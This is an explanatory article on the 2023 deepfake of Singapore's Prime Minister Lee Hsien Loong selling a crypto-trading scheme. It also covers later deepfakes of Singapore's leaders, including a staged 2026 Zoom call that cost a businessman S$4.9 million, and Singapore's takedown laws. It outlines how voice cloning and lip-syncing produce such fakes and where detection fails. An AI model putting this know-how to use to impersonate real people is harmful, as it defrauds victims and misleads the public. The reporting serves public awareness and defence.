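# The December 2023 deepfake of Singapore's Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong promoting a crypto scam

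## The fake interview of December 2023 and Lee's warning

In late December 2023, a doctored television interview circulated on social media. It appeared to show Lee Hsien Loong, then Prime Minister of Singapore, recommending an automated cryptocurrency trading scheme. On 29 December, Lee posted the clip on his Facebook and Instagram accounts, called it a scam and asked people not to respond to it.

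The clip was a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Three months later, it was the first case listed in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024).

### The real interview and the fake one

The scammers started from a genuine broadcast. *Leaders Talk* is a programme on CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster CCTV, and its guests are heads of state and people of similar rank. Its host, Zou Yun, interviewed Lee on 17 March 2023 at the Istana, the official residence of Singapore's president, where the prime minister also has an office. The interview aired a week later, as Daud (2023) reported at the time in *Statesmanship, give-and-take & cooperation needed for world to accommodate China's rise*.

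The official transcript, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with CCTV-13 for Leaders' Talk* (2023), covers topics including China's new leadership team, the Suzhou Industrial Park, the South China Sea and Lee's student years in mathematics. It contains nothing about cryptocurrency or Elon Musk. The closest topic is digital trade agreements, which the two speakers discussed briefly. The scammers wanted to exploit people's trust in Lee. When Zou asked him in the real interview how he gets people to trust him, he replied that it takes time, and that people have watched him for many years and compare what he says with what he does.

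In the fake version, Lee and the presenter talked about an investment platform instead. *Singapore PM Lee issues warning after deepfake video of him*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, quotes the fake Lee describing a government-sanctioned "transformative investment platform envisioned by Elon Musk". MustShareNews' *Deepfake Videos Of S'pore Ministers Circulate On Social Media* and, six months later, TODAY's *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos of him* (2024) both give the phrase as "revolutionary investment platform designed by Elon Musk". One reporter may have paraphrased, or there may have been two versions of the clip, since Lee wrote that several such videos were circulating. The claim of government approval appears in all the accounts, and it probably helped the scam more than Musk's name did, because a Singaporean who hears the Prime Minister vouch for a scheme has little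 reason to check whether it is licensed.

The video promoted a trading robot. According to Connected to India's *Singapore PM Lee Hsien Loong targeted by deepfake interview promoting crypto-scam*, the fake Lee praised "quantum-computing algorithms" that could analyse market trends, choose investments and carry out the trades. He called the product "essentially hands-free crypto-trading with a track record of success". News coverage treated the video as a deepfake of Lee, but the scammers had also faked the words of the presenter, a journalist, who closed the clip by urging viewers to click a link and register for the platform to earn "passive income".

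### How such a clip is made

Deepfake scam videos rely mainly on two techniques, voice cloning and lip-syncing. Voice cloning generates new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Lip-syncing alters the mouth in existing footage to match a new soundtrack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied hundreds of scam domains up to June 2024. It reported in *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web* that in most cases the scammers appear to have taken a legitimate video, added AI-generated audio, and then used lip-syncing software to fit the speaker's lips to the new words.

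To fake a voice, a scammer needs a script and a sample of the person's speech, and many hours of a prime minister's speech are available online. Software copies the features that make the voice recognisable, such as its pitch and rhythm, and uses them to speak the script. Gerald Giam, an opposition MP, told Singapore's Parliament in April 2024 that some systems needed as little as three seconds of speech, in an exchange reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Trend in Number of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Cloning Scams* (2024).

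Chen and Xu (2026) write in *LADDER* that a lip-sync generator changes only the mouth, so the fake is cheap to make and hard to spot. Face swapping, which is older and better known, puts one person's face on another person's head, and the mouth still follows a real speaker. In a lip-synced video, the mouth is generated, but nearly everything else is real, including the eyes, the hands, the studio and the nodding.

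That nodding can reveal the fake, at least to a machine. When people talk, their heads and lips move together. In a lip-synced clip, the head still moves to the original sentence, about Belt and Road investment, say, while the lips form a new one about crypto. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this mismatch, which scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors need such a cue because newer generators match speech better and leave fewer visible flaws.

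Fakes are harder to spot by eye. Their mouths don't always move too much, despite a common belief that they do. When Chen and Xu tested five generators, Wav2Lip moved the mouth about 38 per cent more than real speakers do, while IP-LAP moved it 29 per cent less. Heavy video compression also hid much of the evidence and lowered their own detector's score from 0.925 to 0.738 on the same scale. That matters for clips on social media, which lose quality as people save and re-upload them. These measurements were made in 2026 on known generators in a laboratory, so they cannot show how good the Lee clip was, but they do explain why odd mouth movements are an unreliable way to spot a fake.

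Official footage of a leader is useful to scammers because a library of footage lets the software capture a person's facial expressions and way of speaking, as Chia explained in *Public urged to be on guard*, a Straits Times article of 30 December 2023. Official interviews are long and well lit, with clean sound, and anyone can download them. But Chia also described a research program at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University that needs only one photograph and a voice recording to animate a face. The bigger advantage of a real interview is probably that the scammer does not have to fake things like the set, the presenter and the channel's name. Deepfakes are also cheap, and Unit 42 found that a video typically cost between $60 and $500 to commission.

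Lee called the clips "audio deepfake videos" and said the scammers mimicked "our voices and images". Mothership, a Singapore news site, also wrote that someone had manipulated his voice. Lip-syncing is the most likely explanation for the images. Lee described that technique in a later fake, from June 2024, according to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Nobody has published a technical examination of the December clip. The software and the recording used as the voice sample remain unknown, and it is unclear whether the scammers cloned the presenter's voice or used a generic one. The database's entry, *Incident 985*, identifies the tools only as "deepfake technology" and "synthetic audio generation technology".

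### Three weeks in December

Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister and Finance Minister, had already given a similar warning on 11 December, when he wrote on Facebook that deepfakes of him endorsing commercial products were going around. In the same post he denied a rumour that the Government was about to bring back the "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its Covid-19 lockdown of 2020.

Accounts differ on whether AI had any part in the rumour. Mothership described videos that both sold products and spread the lockdown story, but the Straits Times headline preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 987* lists the rumour and the fake endorsements separately. The harms also differ, since a false endorsement is used to take people's savings, while a false lockdown story misleads the public about what its government is doing. Wong briefly warned about both falsehoods. Lee did something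 similar on 29 December, when he ended a post about investment fraud by predicting that the use of deepfakes "to spread disinformation" would grow.

By 28 December another video of Wong was on Facebook and Instagram, and this one was plainly an investment scam. It used footage that The Straits Times, the country's main English-language daily, had recorded when Wong stopped to answer reporters' questions. The Straits Times' *Deepfake video of DPM Wong promoting investment scam circulating online* (2023) described the mouth as "noticeably altered" to fit a voice-over that copied the pitch and intonation of his real voice. The newspaper's logo appeared in the top right-hand corner. Its publisher, SPH Media, denied that it or the paper had created or published the video. The police confirmed receiving a report about it, according to MustShareNews.

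Ho Ching, Lee's wife and the former chief executive of the state investment company Temasek, appeared in a third fake. It ran as an advertisement before YouTube videos. Google, which owns YouTube, took the advertisement down and closed the channel behind it. As Chia reported, Google did not say whether anyone had vetted the advertisement before approving it, and the uploader is unknown. Google said YouTube would soon require creators to disclose realistic synthetic content, but this rule depends on uploaders' honesty and so would do little to stop fraudsters.

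Lee posted his own warning on the morning of Friday 29 December, Singapore time. Some foreign reports give 28 December, which time zones would explain, since early Friday in Singapore is still Thursday in Europe and America. The post began "'Tis the season for scams!" and was signed LHL, which indicated that Lee had written it himself. He said the scammers had turned real footage from official events into "very convincing but completely bogus videos", and added that Wong had been a target too.

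Lee advised people not to respond to videos promising guaranteed returns or "giveaways", and to report them through the ScamShield Bot on WhatsApp. The bot is part of ScamShield, the Singapore government's service for checking and reporting suspected scams. He directed anyone who wanted to see what he had really said to the Prime Minister's Office channel on YouTube. He also thanked the "alert Singaporeans" who had flagged the fake to him.

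Posting the clip with the warning showed people what to look out for, and it also put the fake in front of Lee's own followers. Six months later, in response to a different kind of deepfake, he told the public not to share such videos even to say that they were false, because viewers might not read the comment, TODAY reported.

### How far it spread, and who made it

Very little is known about the clip's reach. The SCMP report placed it on "social media platforms in recent days", and Chiu (2023), in *PM Lee and DPM Wong warn of deepfake videos of them online*, wrote only that it was circulating online. The coverage does not give a view count, identify the first uploader or mention anyone who lost money after watching the clip.

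Lee's post does not establish whether anybody paid a platform to show the clip. The one hint that somebody did is his request that people report scams, fake news or "ads like the video here". He may have seen the clip in an advertising slot, or he may have meant only that it was advertising something. The Ho Ching video ran as a paid advertisement, but that is not evidence of how scammers distributed this one.

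It is also unclear who was responsible for the clip. Chia wrote the day after Lee's post that it was not known who was involved, and no police finding has since become public. When a member of Parliament asked how many deepfake scams people had reported in 2023, the minister, K Shanmugam, answered that the police had not been tracking such cases. They had received some reports in which complainants alleged the use of deepfakes, but "the number is not high", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams* (2024). He gave the same answer in August 2024. Without a count, a low number of reports is weak evidence of low harm, because a victim may never learn that the video was synthetic, and a police officer recording an investment fraud has no particular need to note what the advertisement looked like.

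Researchers at Unit 42 found the closest lead, a deepfake of Lee on a website promoting "Quantum AI", a bogus trading scheme that mostly used Musk's likeness. The page offered to turn $250 into $9,000, beside what looked like a news interview with a Singapore flag in the background. The December clip also features Musk, quantum computing and effortless trading. But Unit 42 did not identify its video as that clip, and scammers used the same pitch in several countries with different famous people. The researchers thought a single group was probably behind many of these campaigns, but they could not name it. Most of the sites used the same popular content delivery network, a shared hosting service that makes their operators hard to trace.

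Their work does show what typically happens after someone clicks such a link. The visitor fills in a form with a name and telephone number, and a caller then asks for about $250 to open an account. An app shows small profits. The caller presses for larger deposits and may allow a small withdrawal to build confidence. When the victim tries to withdraw the rest, the scammers demand fees or cite a tax problem, and they may eventually lock the account and keep the money. It is not known whether the link in the Lee clip led to this exact routine. If it did, the deepfake played a part only in the first few minutes, and people on the telephone carried out the rest of the scam.

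### The same pitch in 2022

Fraudsters were using Lee's name to sell cryptocurrency well before the December 2023 deepfake. On 30 April 2022, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake News Articles Masquerading As Prime Minister Lee* warned of online articles in which he supposedly endorsed Bitcoin and Ethereum as safe and highly lucrative. Five weeks later, the force's *Police Advisory On Fake News Articles* (2022) warned of articles that falsely showed him backing "auto-trading programs" such as BitIQ, which supposedly generated massive profits.

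BitIQ was essentially the same hands-free trading promoted in the 2023 clip, and the scammers reached victims in much the same way. The 2022 articles were usually paid advertisements made to look like news. They linked to a different website that offered trading in cryptocurrency or other financial products, and people who left their contact details there would usually get a call from a "representative".

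So the scheme already had all its parts without AI, including the use of a news outlet's authority. By December 2023, viewers no longer had to trust an unfamiliar website's account of what the Prime Minister had said, as readers did in 2022, because they could watch him appear to say it, in his own voice, on a real programme. This helped the fraudsters, but nobody has measured how much, and without figures for either the articles or the clip, we cannot say which took more money.

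In 2022, the police advised people to look up a company and its representatives in the registers of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, before investing. This advice applied equally to the platform in the video, because people can check the registers without having to judge whether the man on the screen is real.

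## Later deepfakes of Singapore's leaders, 2024 to 2026

Lee stepped down as Prime Minister in May 2024 after twenty years in office. Lawrence Wong succeeded him, and Lee stayed in government as Senior Minister. Scammers kept using both men's faces. At first they made online adverts aimed at the general public, but by May 2026 they had staged a video meeting for one businessman, who lost at least S$4.9 million. Other deepfakes, which weren't selling anything, showed Lee talking about the South China Sea.

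### The National Day message, early June 2024

On 2 June 2024, Lee warned on Facebook about a video in which he seemed to ask viewers to sign up for an investment with guaranteed returns. The scammers had altered footage of his 2023 National Day Message, the prime minister's annual independence day address. Lee explained in the post that they had imitated his voice, laid the fake audio over the real footage and matched his mouth to it. His screenshot of the video had the subtitle "I am glad to present you a new investment", according to The Star's *Ex-Singapore PM Lee warns that video of him promoting investment scam* (2024). This footage was probably easier to doctor than the television interview used in December 2023, because Lee speaks alone, with no presenter to fake.

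Lee did not name the product. DL News' *Deepfake of Singapore leader hawking crypto shows rise of AI-powered fraud* identified it as Quantum AI and said the video had appeared as an advert on social media. (The article dates the original speech to 2024, but Lee said it was the previous year's message.) Unit 42 found the same brand beside a deepfake of Lee, but this is weak evidence that one group made both videos, since anyone can copy a name. Hong Kong's securities regulator had issued an alert about Quantum AI in May, so a viewer who looked up the name could have found an official warning.

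Neither Lee nor the news reports mentioned anyone who had lost money, and nobody published a count of views. Lee went further than he had in December, asking people not to believe any scam advert in which he "or any other Singapore public office holder" promoted an investment product. Free Press Journal's *Singapore SM Lee Hsien Loong Again Targeted By Deepfakes* (2024) reproduced most of the post. This advice works however good the fake is, because a viewer only has to notice that a politician is promoting an investment.

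### Fake remarks on foreign policy, late June 2024

That advice did not help with the next fakes, two TikTok videos that showed Lee apparently discussing relations between the United States and China amid tensions in the South China Sea, and both countries' relations with the Philippines. The first, from 21 June, used footage of his last media interview as prime minister. The second, from 25 June, used what looked like his speech at the 2022 National Day Rally, the prime minister's main annual policy address.

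TODAY reported more than 190,000 plays for the first video and more than 146,000 for the second. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 988* gives "over 190,000 views" for both together, which is too low, because TODAY's counts add up to more than 336,000. One person can play a video several times, and nobody measured how many viewers believed what they heard. Neither Lee nor TODAY repeated the false remarks in detail, so it is unclear whether the fake Lee took a side.

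Lee responded publicly on 27 June, about six days after the first video went online. He wrote that the motive might not be commercial, but "their malicious intent is clear". He said somebody wanted to pass the views off as his own or the government's, which he called "dangerous and potentially harmful to our national interests". He asked people to report the videos to the platform and pointed them to official channels for his real speeches. TikTok said the next day that it had acted to remove the videos. Its rules ban AI-generated content that falsely shows a public figure taking a position on a political issue, as well as false endorsements of products.

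These fakes were harder to dismiss than the adverts. A former prime minister would be unlikely to sell a trading robot, but Lee often talks about China and America, and he noted that the fakes dealt with "subjects which I have spoken about". A viewer who doubted the videos had to compare them with what he had said, which takes more effort than rejecting a sales pitch.

Nobody has publicly identified the maker of the videos. The database classes them as disinformation, separately from the two investment frauds that used Lee's face. They also differ from deepfakes of election candidates, since Singapore was not holding an election and the remarks concerned foreign policy. A month later, RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argued that deepfakes combined with cyberattacks threaten national security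 as well as elections and scam victims. In this case the danger remained a possibility, as Lee did not say that any foreign government had mistaken the remarks for his.

### Wong and the residency offers, March 2025

On 7 March 2025, Wong warned on Facebook and X that scammers were using deepfakes and images of him to sell cryptocurrency, money-making schemes and help with permanent residency applications. Members of the public had written in about them, and he had seen some on his own feed. Some of the videos used an AI-cloned voice, according to CNA's *PM Wong warns of deepfakes of him promoting scam products, services* (2025). Neither Wong nor CNA identified the original footage or said how much money was lost.

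Wong told people not to respond or share personal information, to report the scams through ScamShield and to file a police report if they had fallen victim. The Standard reported that his posts included screenshots of himself beneath a red sign that marked them as scams. A label inside the picture stays with it, so the sign avoided the problem of unread comments that had worried Lee.

The residency offer was a new kind of bait. (Connected to India's *Deepfakes in Singapore* (2025) took Wong's "PR" to mean public relations, but in Singapore it usually stands for permanent residence.) The government grants permanent residence, so the Prime Minister is more obviously connected with it than with cryptocurrency. The offer also probably targeted a different group, foreigners who hope to stay in Singapore.

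People do lose money to adverts of this type. In April 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scam Variant Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements And Posts* (2026) reported at least 24 cases since the start of the year in which adverts or posts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram offered help with residency applications. The victims lost about S$397,000, or roughly S$16,500 each. But the police did not connect these cases with the deepfakes of Wong, and such adverts can deceive people without showing a politician.

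### Did the adverts find victims?

Coverage of the Lee and Wong adverts has not identified any victims. The closest to a first-hand account comes from a retiree, now 69, who was not fooled. In July 2025, he was watching music videos on YouTube when an advert showed Lee promoting a cryptocurrency investment. He told Lianhe Zaobao (*深伪科技以假乱真 谨慎求证辨明真伪*, 2026) that it looked convincing at first, but the voice sounded mechanical and the intonation unnatural. He had also read in the news that scammers were making deepfakes of politicians.

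The police and the National Crime Prevention Council sponsored the article, and a man who spots the scam is a convenient example for a public education campaign. We cannot infer from his experience how most viewers react, but it suggests that press coverage of earlier fakes can put people on their guard. It also shows that adverts with Lee's face were still reaching YouTube users a year after his June 2024 warnings.

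As with the December clip, the lack of named victims is not good evidence that the adverts failed. The police still do not count AI-related scams as a separate category, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

The same article describes another fraud, in which a deepfake did lead to a large payment. In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company joined a video meeting about restructuring the regional business. The chief financial officer and other executives he thought he was meeting were all deepfakes. On their instructions, he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's account to another corporate account in Singapore. He became suspicious when they asked for a further US$1.4 million, and he alerted the company's bank. The first payment had already gone on to Hong Kong, but the authorities there and in Singapore recovered it. Fourteen months later, scammers used much the same plan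 but impersonated members of a cabinet instead of company executives.

### The staged Zoom call of May 2026

The Singapore Police Force issued the first public alert on 6 May 2026, in its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). Scammers posing as senior officials were inviting people to a virtual meeting with the President and ministers. They asked each target for an email address, sent a non-disclosure agreement to sign and requested a copy of the target's identity card. Some victims had realised it was a scam only when they were asked for more money, or when they checked with the person being impersonated.

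Eight days later, the police reported a much larger loss. The Singapore Police Force's second advisory, *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), issued on 14 May, warned that the scammers seemed to be targeting business people who had dealt with government officials before. These people would find a message from a senior civil servant unusual but plausible.

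The victim first received a WhatsApp message from an account with a profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Wong. He also received an email in the Secretary's name from an account with Proton, an email provider open to anyone. The scammers had put the Secretary's name and office into the address. The email asked for urgent funding in connection with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz.

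The scammers attached a forged letter of guarantee with the Prime Minister's signature, which promised that the Singapore Government would repay the money within 15 business days. They also asked the victim to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he did. The letter was probably meant to make the payment look like a short loan with no risk, and the agreement to give him a reason not to mention it to a colleague, a lawyer or his bank.

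The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (16 May 2026) describes footage the police obtained of the Zoom call that followed. The call appeared to include President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Prime Minister Wong, the minister Indranee Rajah and people from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Canada's foreign minister, a diplomatic adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and representatives of the investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre also appeared to take part. The host introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants, which made his presence seem natural.

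The officials gave a briefing on the strait, and a deepfake of Wong closed the meeting with remarks that acknowledged the victim's attendance. The police did not say whether the remarks included the man's name. If they did, the scammers must have made at least that part of the video for him, whereas they could have reused a general thank-you to the private-sector guests with other targets.

After the call, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately and persuaded him to pay. The victim made a series of transfers totalling at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) to a corporate bank account that the scammers had supplied. He later felt that something was wrong and on 14 May contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who knew of no such meeting. The police published their warning that evening. They did not give the dates of the call or the transfers, so it is unclear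 whether their first alert came early enough to help him.

Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), said such an approach works on experienced people because senior executives are used to making quick decisions when a matter is sensitive or touches the national interest, and scammers exploit this habit. SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026) summarises the Shin Min Daily News report that carried his comments. His explanation is a general opinion, and the victim has not publicly explained his own reasons.

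### Signs of forgery in the footage

The police listed three flaws in the recording:

- The speech did not match the speakers' lips. The police took this to mean that the scammers had laid false audio over pre-recorded video.
- All the speech came through one account for the whole call. In a real meeting, each person's voice comes through that person's own account.
- The background was distorted, and part of the Zoom logo was hidden in a way that did not fit the foreground. The police read this as a sign of AI manipulation.

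So the victim was most likely watching a prepared video that looked like a meeting. Some accounts suggest otherwise. In *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, Beltran (2026) wrote that a fake Wong "connected to a Zoom call" and thanked a stranger for his time, which sounds like live impersonation. The South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam* called the whole conference AI-generated. The police had encouraged this view on 14 May by saying that deepfake technology had fabricated the participants. Two days later, once they had the footage, they said more narrowly that the scammers had used the technology to edit "some portions" of the conference.

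A scammer can answer questions through a live deepfake but not through a recording, so an unexpected question to the Prime Minister might have exposed the fraud. Few guests, however, would interrupt a president and two foreign dignitaries during a briefing.

The first flaw also suggests that some of the video was cruder than the National Day fake of 2024, in which the scammers had matched Lee's mouth to the words. Yet this fraud brought in far more money than any known payment linked to the adverts. The flaws were easier for the police to spot, because they had a recording and knew it was fake. The victim saw the call live, and Zoom users are accustomed to poor synchronisation and odd backgrounds.

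### From one clip for everyone to one chosen victim

The December 2023 clip was the same for every viewer, and another thousand views cost the scammers little, so they could succeed even if almost everyone ignored it. The US$3.8 million that one man sent in 2026 equals about 15,200 first deposits of US$250, the typical sum in Unit 42's study. Scammers would need fewer victims if some made later deposits, but the comparison shows why they might spend days preparing for a single target.

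The 2026 method needed more work from people. The scammers had to pick a victim with suitable contacts, forge a letter and an agreement, write as the Secretary to the Cabinet and play the lawyer. The deepfake came in the middle and appeared to confirm a story the victim had already read in an email. The parts of the scam supported each other. Seeing the fake Prime Minister at the meeting could ease the victim's doubts about the email, and the signed guarantee could reassure him if the lawyer seemed pushy.

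A deepfake on a private call is also harder to expose than one in a public advert. Members of the public spotted the fake adverts of Lee and told him about them, so he could warn everyone else. Nobody outside the Zoom call could see it, and the victim had signed a promise to keep quiet.

### Arrests, and Lee's mock scam call

The police said on 14 May that they had charged three people on 9 May over SIM card offences linked to earlier cases of the same type. The charges do not concern the S$4.9 million fraud itself. Two of the three are probably the pair in the Singapore Police Force's *Malaysian Man And Singaporean Woman To Be Charged For Their Suspected Involvement* (2026), since the date and type of offence match. According to the police, the man, aged 28, had used real customers' details to register extra SIM cards, and the woman, aged 51, had supplied cards registered with another person's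 information. Scammers later used the phone lines in impersonation scams. Local SIM cards are useful to syndicates abroad because a local number looks familiar and leads investigators to the wrong person. The people who supply the cards need not know anything about the fake meetings.

No arrest for the large fraud or recovery of the money had become public by mid-August 2026. Beltran wrote in July that the receiving account no longer existed.

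Prime Minister Wong also warned about messages from a fake Cabinet Secretary who was "arranging meetings on my behalf". Sumsub's *Deepfake Zoom Scam Impersonating Singapore PM Costs Victim Over $3.8m* (2026) quotes him as adding that officials would never use such messages to ask for money. On 14 May, the police's standard advice listed things that officials never do "over emails or phone calls", including asking for money transfers, and on 16 May the police added video calls.

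Lee gave the same advice in a short Facebook film on 30 July 2026. In it, he answers a call from someone who claims to be Lee and says that his bank account is compromised and he must move his money at once. He hangs up and tells viewers that no official will ever ask them to transfer money over the phone, "Not the police, and certainly not me!" He advises anyone unsure to call the ScamShield helpline on 1799. In the caption, he mentioned the fake video conference and wrote that "any of us can be taken in".

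AsiaOne's *'A call from me?* (2026) reported the film and said that the victim of the Zoom fraud had seen a video of Wong requesting "urgent funding assistance". According to the police, that request was in the email. The difference affects how well Lee's advice fits the case. Lee's imaginary scammer demands money within seconds, while the businessman received a written request with a guarantee, sat through a meeting and then dealt with a supposed lawyer, who was not posing as an official. The official advice applied most clearly to the email, and a call to the Secretary's real office at that stage would have ended the fraud before the meeting.

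## How Singapore acts against scam deepfakes

When Lee warned about the fake interview on 29 December 2023, Singapore could not yet use a law suited to such clips, the Online Criminal Harms Act, which Parliament had passed on 5 July. Officials gained the power to order content offline on 1 February 2024, nearly five weeks after Lee's post, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA) on 1 February 2024* (2024). They gained the power to set standing rules for platforms on 24 June.

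In the meantime, platforms could still remove scams voluntarily, as Google did with the Ho Ching advert. In the first week of the new powers, the Ministry of Communications and Information told parliament that the government expected platforms to take down scam content as soon as they detected it (*MCI's response to PQ on Regulations to Tackle Deepfake Software*, 2024).

The Act covers online crime in general, so it applies to a fraudulent advert whether the advert uses a deepfake, a crudely edited video or no video at all. The home affairs minister explained in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Process for Coordinating Technical Takedown* (2024) that the police follow the same takedown procedures and investigation timelines in each case. This saves time because officers do not have to prove that AI made a clip to have it removed.

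### Directions against a clip, an account or a website

Officials known as designated officers can send a direction to an online service, an organisation or an individual. For most crimes they need a reasonable suspicion that the online activity furthers an offence. For scams the threshold is lower: they need only suspect, or have reason to believe, that someone is preparing or carrying out a scam, so they can act before anyone loses money. Five kinds of direction exist, and each would reach a different part of a fraud like the one of December 2023:

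- A stop communication direction tells the person who posted the clip to stop showing it, or anything substantially similar, to people in Singapore.
- A disabling direction tells the platform to hide the clip from users in Singapore, and can include identical copies.
- An account restriction direction tells the platform to stop the uploader's account from reaching people in Singapore.
- An access blocking direction tells internet providers to block the website behind the link.
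- An app removal direction tells an app store to withdraw an app, such as a fake trading app, from its Singapore storefront.

The first is of little use against an anonymous scammer abroad. Blocking the website is probably more effective because many adverts can lead to the same page, although scammers can register a new site.

If a service ignores a direction, the Act's Competent Authority, a regulator within the police force, can order all or part of the service blocked in Singapore. The government can also prosecute. Anyone who received a direction or made the material can ask a designated officer to reconsider the direction, then appeal to a tribunal consisting of a district judge or magistrate.

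The police now issue these directions in bulk. Goh Pei Ming, Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, reported over 70,000 website-blocking directions for the year to early September, with only six requests for reconsideration (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). Goh took the few requests as a sign of accuracy. They are some evidence of it, but a scammer has no reason to appeal, and the owner of a small foreign website may never notice that Singapore has blocked it.

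### Why a POFMA correction does little against an advert

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), already in force in December 2023, lets a minister act against a false statement of fact online when doing so is in the public interest. In *Generative AI and deepfakes* (2024), the lawyers Wong Pei-Ling and Samuel Lee list what counts as the public interest, including national security, public finances, friendly relations with other countries, elections and public confidence in the government. A deepfake of the Prime Minister endorsing a trading robot could plausibly meet that test, though a similar deepfake of a celebrity might not.

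The minister can order whoever spread the falsehood to post a correction or to stop spreading it. The minister can also order a platform to show a correction to everyone in Singapore who saw the falsehood, or to disable access to it. The government can also use POFMA to label deceptive deepfakes, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether Protective Measures against Perpetrators* (2024).

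A correction notice works poorly against fraud, though it suits a political rumour, where readers can compare the claim with the government's answer and decide for themselves. The scammer will not post the notice and can abandon the account. Once a viewer leaves a telephone number, the scam moves to calls, where no platform can add a label. A later notice from the platform might still help someone who has paid US$250 and is considering a larger deposit. But the useful POFMA power against scams is the power to disable access, and since February 2024 the police have been able to do the same on suspicion of a scam alone.

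POFMA fits the TikTok videos of June 2024 better. The videos contained no request for money, so they are harder to treat as preparation for a scam, and they bear directly on relations with other countries.

### Codes of practice for large platforms

Directions mostly deal with content after it has appeared, while the codes of practice are meant to stop it earlier. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Online Criminal Harms Act on Codes of Practice* (2024) sets out the terms of the first two codes, which took effect on 26 June 2024. One covered Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, Telegram and WeChat. The other covered the marketplace Carousell and three parts of Facebook, including its advertising business.

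Both codes required the services to look for suspected scams themselves, give law enforcement a fast channel for reports, take reasonable steps against fake accounts and bots, and report annually on their actions. Most of these duties were due by 31 December 2024. The second code also required the services to check sellers and advertisers against government records. This matters more for a deepfake advert because the check could link the advert to a real person.

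Facebook at first had to check only the advertisers it considered risky, so the company that sold the adverts made much of the early judgement about whom to check. The ministry said it would require checks on all advertisers by April 2025 if reports of scam adverts did not drop significantly in the second half of 2024. YouTube, where the Ho Ching fake had run, was not on either list.

A platform that breaks a code may receive a notice to fix the breach. Under the original Act, ignoring that notice is a crime punishable by a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

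### The orders to Meta

Under the Act, the Competent Authority can also issue an implementation directive, which orders a single company to adopt a particular measure. On 3 September 2025, Goh announced that the first would go to Meta, the owner of Facebook, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. The police issued it on 24 September, with a deadline of 30 September.

Adverts like those that had used Lee and Wong prompted the directive to Meta. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the authorities saw more scammers using videos or images of senior office holders on Facebook, and the police disrupted about 2,000 such adverts and accounts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025), Meta had to enhance facial recognition in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there. The possible fines for not complying were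 the same as for ignoring a notice under the codes.

Facial recognition compares a face in an advert with pictures of a known person. It can find Lee in a lip-synced fake, however good the editing is, because the fake still contains most of his real face. A person or other software must then decide whether the advert is a fraud or a genuine use of his picture.

In mid-October the minister told Parliament that the authorities would judge Meta's compliance from documents due by 31 October, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025). Three months later, the ministry's *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) gave the first account of results. The police had seen fewer Facebook scams that impersonated the office holders on their list, but scammers had switched to impersonating people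 who were not on it. The ministry gave no figures for either change, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fraud had shifted to people outside the list.

A second directive, issued on 27 January 2026, required Meta to protect the remaining government office holders by 31 January and people whom the police considered at high risk of impersonation by 28 February. Meta also had to apply facial recognition to notable Facebook users in Singapore, in phases, by 30 June. Apple and Google have also received directives against impersonation scams, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

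The Singapore Police Force (2026) announced in September that better information sharing had led Meta to act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked entities, pages and accounts that year. The figure measures effort and covers every kind of scam. A month later, the force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook adverts in which AI-generated officers offered to recover money lost to scams. If the scammers invented those officers, a system that looks for the faces of real people would not be able to match them.

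### Stricter rules in 2026

On 17 August 2026 the police issued new codes that rely less on recognising faces. Social media platforms must refuse any advert they have reason to suspect of helping a scam, and check advertisers' identities against government records. They may carry adverts for financial products only from advertisers licensed in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). In 2022 the police had told the public to look up investment firms in the regulator's registers, but the new rule makes platforms responsible for that check. It would bar adverts for an unlicensed trading robot even if the video were flawless, though it would not stop someone from posting the same clip without paying. Platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply.

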